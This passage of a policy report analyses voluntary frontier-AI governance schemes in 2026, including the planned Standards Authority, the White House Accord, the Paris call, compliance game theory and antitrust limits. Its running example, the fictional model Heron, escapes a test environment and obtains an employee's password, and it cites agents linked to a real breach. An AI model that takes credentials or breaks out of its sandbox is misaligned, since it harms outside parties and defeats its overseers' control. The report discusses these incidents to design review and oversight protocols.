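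In June, Dario Amodei argued for a stronger authority, a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration with legal power to block unsafe models. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a three-step plan in which developers would admit embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. The news agency ANI summarised the plan this way in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

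Neither the evaluators nor the coordination would require a developer to stop and wait for a review. Coordination could slow Heron and every competing model equally without anyone checking whether Heron was safe.

### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

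As far as its founders have confirmed, the authority is still only a plan. None of the three companies is known to have announced a launch, and OpenAI's statement of 15 September, the closest thing to first-hand evidence, described work in progress. Claims that the authority is already operating need confirmation from a founder.

The companies had first wanted to build the body with the government. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. But Hassabis had relied on the government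 to make the test compulsory later, and an authority without government oversight has no obvious way to do that.

According to 李, the working group has four tasks in mind:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's deployment
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying what companies must do to fulfil their earlier voluntary commitments
- accrediting independent auditors.

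Accreditation could be the most useful of these. The Accord that six companies signed a few days after the report appeared requires an external auditor but lets each company choose its own. An accrediting body could reject an auditor that lacked the skills or had a financial tie to its client.

The authority would also need to protect its independence. The candidates under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, though the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. Barnes would be advising a body that might accredit METR, and Christiano one that sets standards for OpenAI. Both have the right expertise, so the practical remedy is to keep them out of those decisions. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White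 House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive.

In September the working group had also not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the federal testing centre, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group had not settled the membership rules either. The authority would set benchmarks to determine which models need assessment, and the first round was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers. The standards might apply to them too if their models later reached the benchmark, but without a membership agreement this may mean only that the authority publishes an opinion.

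A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the whole approach and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. The authority would differ from the Forum if developers had to submit their models and accept its findings, but the reported plans do not yet include either requirement.

### The White House Accord

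Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The text is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a copy of an ANI report, quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
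2. An internal team ensures that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord goes further than a release test because its controls start during training. If OpenAI had applied all four layers before July, the internal team would have had to ask why its agents could reach the internet, and a board committee might have heard about the alarm of 27 June. But the auditor assesses the controls rather than the project. If Larkfield's monitor worked as intended but Heron was still too dangerous to release, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor worked without having to address the danger.

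"As intended" also lets each company define success. Suppose Larkfield intends its monitor to catch half of all violations and a competitor intends to catch 95 per cent. Both could receive a favourable audit if they reach their targets. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, so they could agree on a single detection rate. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

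The Accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The White House set them out in a statement quoted in a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

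Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor may spend January without an agreed text to audit against. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes from a few weeks to a few months, so the board committees may have no finished audit to read at their first meeting. The White House's wording also doesn't make clear whether the six companies will adopt the same minimum standards or each write their own.

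President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The December dates help slightly because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one, and in January journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

### The Paris call

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to the Turkish broadcaster Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which relays a Canadian government statement, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did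 the heads of ten companies, more than the seven counted earlier: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Others can still sign.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to responsibility and accountability throughout the AI industry, and to sharing information and developing early-warning systems. The Canadian news site BetaKit reports that the companies will also permit some independent testing, disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong.

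The early-warning promise fills a gap in the Accord, whose reports go to a company's own board. If Heron obtained an employee's password in a way that might work elsewhere, a warning could let other developers fix the same weakness. The signatories would have to agree on who receives the warning, how quickly they receive it, and which details the developer may withhold.

The shutdown promise is harder to put into practice. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but some signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish the weights of some models, and nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded. The only dependable way to keep an open model out of use is not to release its weights, so the review has to happen before release.

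*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call lacked enforcement power. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The common framework could eventually set firm obligations, but so far the signatories have promised only to build it.

### The schemes compared

The table sets the six schemes against the five parts of a protocol. For the Standards Authority it shows reported plans, which may change.

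| | Trigger | Flag | Review | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | None, though it promotes information sharing | None | None | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | Planned release of a frontier-class model | Developer submits the model up to 30 days before release | The new body tests it for listed dangers | Pass or fail, once the test is compulsory | At first none, later no deployment in the US without a pass |
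| Amodei's plan | None, since evaluators have continuing access | None | Embedded evaluators | Left to the developer | Evaluators' published findings |
| Standards Authority | Benchmarks, not yet written | Incident reports | Third-party tests before deployment | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord | None in common | Internal reports to a board committee | External auditor checks the controls | Left to the developer | Company should fix problems, with no penalty if it does not |
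| Paris call | None yet, pending the common framework | Early warnings and incident reports | Some independent testing | Unspecified | Promise to shut systems down, with no penalty announced |

Of the six, only Hassabis's proposal would eventually require developers to submit a particular model to an outside reviewer before release, and submission would be voluntary at first. The Standards Authority may adopt this requirement, but its reported plans mention only supporting tests. The Accord and the Paris call include commitments to controls, tests and reports, but don't require developers to submit a project and wait for a review. The voluntary federal review has the same limits as the early stage of Hassabis's proposal.

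None of the six would have required Larkfield to tell a reviewer in January that it was about to train Heron. Under the Accord, Larkfield's internal team would have dealt with Heron's higher-than-forecast hacking score in May, and the external auditor might have learned of it later. More people would have heard about the August password incident, because the Accord covers models that enter systems in unintended ways, the Standards Authority plans rules on incident reports, and the Paris signatories promise early warnings. Under Hassabis's proposal, Larkfield would have had no contact with a reviewer until September, a month before Heron's release. Embedded evaluators could have watched all of this, but Larkfield would not have had to wait for their opinion.

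The schemes also cover different companies. Fourteen signed either the Accord or the Paris call, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Amazon, G42, Magic and Naver have safety frameworks but signed neither. A common standard can't simply combine the two agreements, because most signatories have accepted only one of them.

### The minimum clauses

A de facto standard needs a text short enough for companies to adopt and definite enough for an outsider to see when a company has broken it, but it doesn't need a new treaty or organisation. Most of the wording already exists in other documents, including laws whose terms companies could accept voluntarily.

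| Clause in plain words | Closest existing text | What the clause adds |
|---|---|---|
| The standard covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or whose model matches a covered model on agreed tests. | California's SB 53 for the compute figure | The tests, which the Standards Authority plans to choose |
| Covered developers test for the same dangers, against measurable levels that they fix in advance. | The EU Code of Practice, which requires measurable tiers for each systemic risk | One list of dangers and one set of levels for everyone |
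| A developer notifies the reviewer before a covered training run, before wide internal use, and at least 30 days before release. | The UK government's 2023 paper for training, and Hassabis's proposal for release | Notice of internal use, and a minimum period instead of a maximum |
| An outside evaluator examines the evidence and the safeguards, and may publish its conclusions. | The Accord's external audit, and METR's terms at Anthropic for publication | A judgement on the project as well as the controls |
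| The flagged step waits until the reviewer records a decision. | OpenAI's framework, under which some models wait for adequate safeguards | A reviewer other than the developer decides when the wait ends |
| A board committee receives every decision, and signs an explanation if the company rejects the reviewer's advice on any point the decision leaves open. | The Accord's board committee | The signed explanation |
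| A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. | SB 53 | Failed attempts, and warnings to other developers |
| A developer announces any weaker rule before using it, and cannot apply it to work already under review. | The update procedures in all 12 frameworks that METR compared | A common limit on changes |
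| Whoever maintains the standard publishes a list of developers that have and have not complied. | None of the six schemes | The whole clause |

Companies could adopt the clauses on incidents and board committees almost immediately. SB 53 already requires incident reports from the developers it covers, and the six signatories of the Accord have promised the committees. The clause on common dangers would take longer, because Google DeepMind would have to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to test for manipulation, or stop treating manipulation as part of the shared minimum. A company could still track additional dangers under its own framework.

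The notice before training would reveal the most to competitors if it leaked, since it would show when a company was starting a large run. Larkfield could send the details to the reviewer and let the public list show only that it had filed. The notice before internal use would probably meet more resistance, because it could delay a company's own researchers. Requiring it only for wide use, or for use with access to sensitive systems, would exempt small experiments.

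The hold is the hardest clause to agree on. Anthropic, which has promised more outside access than most of its competitors, would set a very high legal bar for one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft the company shared with members of Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only if grave harm was foreseeable and imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

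That bar may be reasonable for a government order that could keep a product off the market, but it would be far too high for a 30-day review. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused damage on that scale. After the server compromise of 5 July, a reviewer at OpenAI would have struggled to show that a billion dollars was at stake, and the evaluations would still have resumed on 7 July. An industry hold should depend on something a reviewer can establish within hours, such as whether a model has crossed a security boundary and whether anyone can explain how.

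The same draft has a more useful rule that would require evaluators to report an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An industry standard could borrow the deadline but have evaluators report to the board committee, and also to the government in the gravest cases. Evaluators would then have to report such risks even if their contract gave the company a say over publication.

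Developers may adopt such clauses because customers ask for them. Baker Botts advises businesses that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers now, since these practices are likely to shape future contracts. A bank that wanted to use Heron could ask Larkfield for the date of each notice, the evaluator's conclusions and any signed explanation from the board. If several large customers asked for the same documents, a developer without them would have to explain why, even if it had not signed the Accord.

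## Getting competing firms to join and stay

Even if customers ask for its review documents, Larkfield will worry about what competitors do while it waits for a decision. Suppose it has one competitor, Norvane, also fictional, and each company can either comply with the protocol or skip the review. The payoffs below combine profit with a company's own interest in avoiding accidents. Larkfield's payoff comes first.

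| | Norvane complies | Norvane skips |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larkfield skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one company skips the review, it launches first and gets a payoff of 4, while the other loses customers and gets 1. If both skip it, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident.

Larkfield does better by skipping, whether Norvane complies or not. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Norvane complies, and 2 instead of 1 if Norvane skips. Norvane faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the real companies.

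A penalty of 2 for skipping reverses the result. The lone skipper's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both skip falls from 2 to 0. Larkfield now does better by complying, getting 3 rather than 2 if Norvane complies and 1 rather than 0 if Norvane skips. Any certain penalty above 1 would be enough, but if only half of all skipped reviews are discovered, a penalty of 2 lowers a skipper's payoff by only 1 on average, and Larkfield has no reason to prefer either choice.

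### When assurance is enough

Now remove the penalty and suppose that an accident would hurt the skipper too, through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its own systems. The lone skipper's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If Norvane complies, Larkfield does better by complying (3 against 2.5). If Norvane skips, Larkfield still does better by skipping (2 against 1). Larkfield no longer needs the threat of a fine, but it does need enough confidence in Norvane. If p is the probability that Norvane complies, Larkfield should comply when:

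3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 2/3. Assurance is harder to get in a larger industry. If Larkfield has four competitors, each 90 per cent likely to comply independently of the others, the chance that all four comply is only 66 per cent. That is just below the two-thirds Larkfield needs if a single non-complying competitor can take its customers.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general form of this calculation and identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies them to the second game, changing one payoff at a time by half a point.

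| Factor | Change in the game | Confidence in Norvane that Larkfield needs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but Larkfield has better evidence that Norvane complies | 67%, which is now easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Both get 3.5 instead of 3 if both comply | 50% |
| Low exposure | A lone complier gets 1.5 instead of 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A lone skipper gets 2 instead of 2.5 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both get 1.5 instead of 2 if both skip | 50% |

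The changes also add up. If a protocol limited exposure and advantage together, Larkfield would need only 33 per cent confidence.

The shared downside of skipping the protocol has already grown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described two months in which the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. If companies expect such interventions whenever the industry fails to police itself, they will find skipping the protocol together less attractive.

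Repeated dealings help too. Suppose, in the first game, that Larkfield and Norvane each comply until the other skips, and skip from then on. A company that skips gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so neither company gains by skipping as long as there is at least an even chance after each round that another will follow. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. If Heron might soon automate AI research and leave Norvane far behind, the threat of future retaliation is a much weaker deterrent at the time when the review matters most.

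Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies can also cooperate while still competing. Larkfield and Norvane, for example, can accept the same review while each tries to build the better model.

Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that the two-choice game leaves out carelessness. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alarm, they had not decided to break an agreement to beat a competitor. A penalty or a promise from Norvane would probably not have changed the outcome, but a rule that paused the run automatically might have.

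### How much rivals should know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race to build AI can become more dangerous when teams know one another's progress, even though trust seems to require openness. In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

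A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each chooses this safety level when μ is less than en:

s = μ / (en)

More teams or more enmity therefore reduce safety. Above that limit, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of a disaster in four settings, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

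| Setting | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When every team knows all the teams' abilities, a leader cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival but can be careful if its lead is wide. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the risks, and they rarely win. The last row is an exception, where full information is safer than private information because ability matters little compared with what a team gains by cutting safety, and enmity is moderate.

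These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, no reviewer and no penalty. No protocol that requires capability tests can achieve the case in the first column, because developers have to learn what their own models can do. In the second and third columns, the effect of sharing depends on the setting.

For flags, the safest course is to share evidence of compliance but not of progress. If Norvane saw Heron's hacking score from May and realised it was only slightly behind, it might cut its own tests to catch up. Norvane can learn that Larkfield filed on time and obeyed the hold without seeing the score, and that information builds the trust Askell and colleagues describe. The score should therefore go only to the reviewers, while competitors learn that a review is open.

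Scores can be only partly secret, because developers publish benchmark results when they release models. A notice that Heron is on hold might encourage Norvane to speed up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also interfere with the trust that agreements need. They suggest reducing enmity in other ways, such as shared technology, joint projects and common aims. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

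### Evidence of competitive pressure

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the statement, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

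*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list of the statement's signatories, made on the day of publication. It has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

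Several signatories described the effects of competitive pressure. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought that competition was making laboratories minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Both can see things that outsiders can't, but neither gave an example of a test that a company had dropped or shortened. Signing was also voluntary, so the list doesn't measure how common such views are among their colleagues.

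Their disagreements are about who should run a protocol and what it should cover. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI isn't sure that automated research is the right thing to control. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned one to a reaction in a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the strongest capabilities into private systems. His concern supports the earlier case for reviewing internal deployment.

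*Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down together, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Joe Carlsmith, another signatory from Anthropic, argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that supporters of restraint should acknowledge its trade-offs. He thinks these can make the available options not worth taking even while a significant risk remains.

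Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is firmer evidence because it altered a rule. The company removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge could have left Anthropic with the lone complier's payoff of 1. The new rule protects it from that, but if every developer adopted the same condition, no company would pause in a close race.

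A company may still pause work despite competition. Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and in August the company held back its largest planned training run. It did this without any promise from its competitors. As in the second game, an accident had made carrying on as before more harmful to the company. But much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's own losses reflected only part of the danger.

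### Objections from companies outside the plan

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve and fears that regulation would slow innovation.

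Some objections to a single industry standard are sound. Engineers who work on a model know its environment better than an outside committee does, and a single standard could repeat the same mistake at every company. Five companies using different methods might find five different faults. A protocol can preserve that variety by specifying what developers must show reviewers and letting each company choose its safeguards.

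The argument is weaker when a company's mistake harms someone else. OpenAI's engineers had good reason to secure their own test environment, but Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, because they don't bear the full cost of that harm. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since it sells the chips that developers use for training. Huang may still be right, but companies that benefit from fast growth are poor judges of whether a delay is worthwhile.

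Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House Accord in September, so they don't oppose every kind of cooperation. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and imposes no hold, and these may be the terms the two companies can accept. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the event without signing, which suggests even mild terms don't guarantee membership.

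李 reports a fear that the planned Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially open-model developers, with little part in writing its rules. Those who write the tests could, even unintentionally, favour methods they already use. Audits are also a greater financial burden for small companies. At $1 million, the moderate audit described earlier would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project but 5 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one.

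In July, supporters of open models published their own letter, which defended the tradition of learning from existing technology and improving it. Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open models, though it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Open developers have some reason to suspect that a closed competitor's safety rules will also protect its business. But Anthropic's concern about misuse still stands even though the company benefits from acting on it. Giving open developers seats on the body that writes the tests would address their suspicion better than exempting their models.

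It is also uncertain whether Chinese developers would join. 李, a financial journalist, points out that decisions about who defines a frontier model and who must undergo assessment could become new factors in competition. This is not an official Chinese position, but a Chinese developer could reasonably say the same about a standard that three American companies wrote. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American laboratories could feasibly coordinate with each other and that an arms race with China was the much greater threat. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety. Neither comment is enough to establish what Chinese companies would sign.

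### Thirty days against a four-month lead

Companies often object that they would lose their lead during a review. Suppose open models trail the best closed models by about four months, a rough figure that varies with the test. A 30-day review would take a quarter of that time. If Larkfield needed separate 30-day reviews before training, wide internal use and release, and had to stop all other work each time, it would lose 90 days of its 120-day lead.

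A well-designed hold disrupts a firm much less because it stops only the flagged step. In May, Heron's training continued while most engineers waited to use it. Larkfield could also prepare the filing for release while the final tests were still running. The hold would then mainly delay sales, which matters to investors but doesn't stop research.

The effect on the lead also depends on how followers catch up. If they build their models independently, a 30-day delay to Heron's release shortens its lead on the market from 120 days to 90. If they learn from Heron's answers after release, the delay holds them back by 30 days too, and the lead stays about the same.

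A close rival is a bigger problem than an open model four months behind. If Norvane were only three weeks behind, a 30-day review could let it overtake the firm under review, unless Norvane faced a review too. A protocol among the few leading developers would therefore remove most of the competitive disadvantage of review, even if it left out slower companies for a while. But it could not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long. After about four months, a developer of open models might release a similar one without review. The leaders would have to use those months to warn defenders and fix known weaknesses.

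### The precedent of DNA screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order have faced a similar choice. A careful company compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. These checks take time, and a customer who doesn't want to wait can order from a company that doesn't do them.

Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 orders a month and only the first screens them. It holds 50 orders for checks, and 49 of them are harmless. If ten of the harmless customers go to the competitor, the first company loses 1 per cent of its orders and still has to pay its reviewers. The one dangerous customer can also go to the competitor, in which case the first company has taken these losses without preventing the danger.

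In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Members therefore need to worry less about losing orders to one another, but a customer can still go to a company outside the group.

Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. In the example, if 300 of the second company's orders came from such researchers, it would lose those 300 by refusing to screen, 30 times as many as its competitor had lost by screening. But a benefit that depends on government policy can disappear. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so suppliers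 could not be sure that this reward for screening would last.

Banks and government agencies could use the same approach by buying only from AI developers that follow the protocol. This would work best for enforcing reviews before release. A DNA company earns nothing from DNA it cannot sell, but Larkfield can use an unreleased Heron to speed up its own research. Buyers therefore have much less influence over internal deployment, unless they make the developer's internal conduct a condition of every contract.

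### Terms that make joining safer

A commitment that starts only when enough rivals have signed removes the risk of going first. If Larkfield signs and Norvane doesn't, the protocol never takes effect and Larkfield gets a payoff of 2, the same as if it had not signed. If both sign and comply, Larkfield gets 3. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called for something similar, asking the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify.

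The condition for starting the protocol has to ensure that the leading developers join, without requiring every company to sign. If every company had to sign, Meta alone could block the protocol, but if any four were enough, four minor developers could start it while the leaders stayed out. Ullas Gargi of Meta, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, suggested the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a model. That treaty could take effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. An AI protocol could likewise require signatures from developers that carry out, say, three-quarters of all training above 10²⁶ FLOP.

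In the first game, however, both companies would sign and then skip the review. A conditional start solves the assurance problem only if a company that skips the review alone would end up worse off, through an accident or a penalty, and if members can find out who has skipped.

An agreement could go further and make all members stop the same kind of work when one of them finds a serious danger. Larkfield could then report Heron's escape from a test environment without falling behind Norvane. But a company that had fallen behind could report a doubtful danger to stop the leader, and members might press one another not to report. An outside reviewer would therefore have to confirm the danger first, and the joint hold should cover only work that shares the same fault. Competition law may limit such agreements even when their purpose is safety.

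Fixed deadlines limit how much a company can lose by complying alone. Larkfield can plan for a 30-day review, but Norvane might overtake Larkfield during an open-ended one. A common starting date also means no company has to go first, as the Accord's deadlines do for its six signatories.

Tiered duties lower the barrier to entry. A small developer whose model is no more capable than one already available could file a two-page notice and receive the half-week first review. Only a company whose model has a new dangerous capability would need the full 30-day review, and a common fund could pay for its first audit. Developers may be tempted to stay just below each threshold, for example by training with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the threshold is 10²⁶, so eligibility for the lighter tier should also depend on test results. Open models that need a full review would have to complete it before publication,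 even if closed models could start with a limited release.

Members also need benefits that firms outside the protocol don't get. Shared test tools, quicker access to qualified reviewers and a certificate that customers recognise would all make complying more worthwhile. Kolt and colleagues would also limit some shared information to developers that contribute, but urgent incident warnings should go to every developer. If Norvane stayed outside and never heard about the flaw that let Heron obtain a password, its customers would bear the risk. The benefits reserved for members should be those that do not directly protect the public.

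The rules for leaving matter as much as the rules for joining. If Larkfield can resign on the day reviewers impose a hold, the hold is only advisory. In the procedure described earlier, the 30-day review, the ten extra days and the appeal take at most 50 days, so a 60-day notice period would outlast any single decision. A departing company should also remain bound by the conditions on work it had already flagged. Its competitors would have the same 60 days to decide whether to stay, so one resignation would not force them all to leave at once.

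## Keeping the agreement within competition law

Larkfield would find it easier to comply if Norvane had promised to stop whenever a reviewer imposed a hold. But a promise between rivals to hold back their products is the kind of agreement that competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists to prevent. Whoever drafts the protocol needs to know which promises a court is likely to accept.

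### The two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. The ban also applies only to agreements, so Larkfield does not break section 1 if it decides on its own to keep Heron off the market for a year.

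Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se* (in themselves), whatever the justification. These include price fixing, bid rigging and agreements between competitors to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason can decide a case. Suppose four AI developers agree to release no new models for six months. Under the per se rule, customers who sue don't have to show that the agreement was unreasonable. Under the rule of reason they do, and the developers can respond with evidence of the agreement's benefits.

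Courts may not count safety as a benefit when judging an agreement that restricts competition. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause in AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. Developers cannot count on that leniency, so they would be safer arguing that their agreement improves competition, for example because a common test lets customers compare models whose safety they could not otherwise judge.

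An antitrust case can hurt a company even if it eventually wins. Felstead lists the risks of years of litigation, treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' losses), and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials choose not to. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against an agreement that is probably legal.

### Four clauses, from safest to riskiest

The ratings below are estimates, since no court has ruled on an AI safety protocol.

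| Clause | Example | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a security vulnerability | Larkfield tells other developers how Heron obtained a password, and how to prevent it | Rule of reason | Low |
| Adopting a common test | All members measure hacking ability on the same 40 software flaws | Rule of reason | Low, unless the test shuts out competitors |
| A joint hold on one flagged model | Members agree that Heron cannot launch until a review ends | Uncertain | Medium if an independent reviewer decides, high if competitors do |
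| An agreed slower pace for all | Every member limits its training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably per se | Very high |

A warning about a vulnerability helps other developers protect their systems without limiting what any of them sells. The risk of breaching competition law grows if Larkfield adds Heron's launch date or describes abilities in a way that could help Norvane plan its own products.

A common test is also usually defensible, but companies have abused safety standards before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the standard-setting process did not make the steel companies immune from antitrust liability. An AI test that only closed models could pass would raise similar suspicions.

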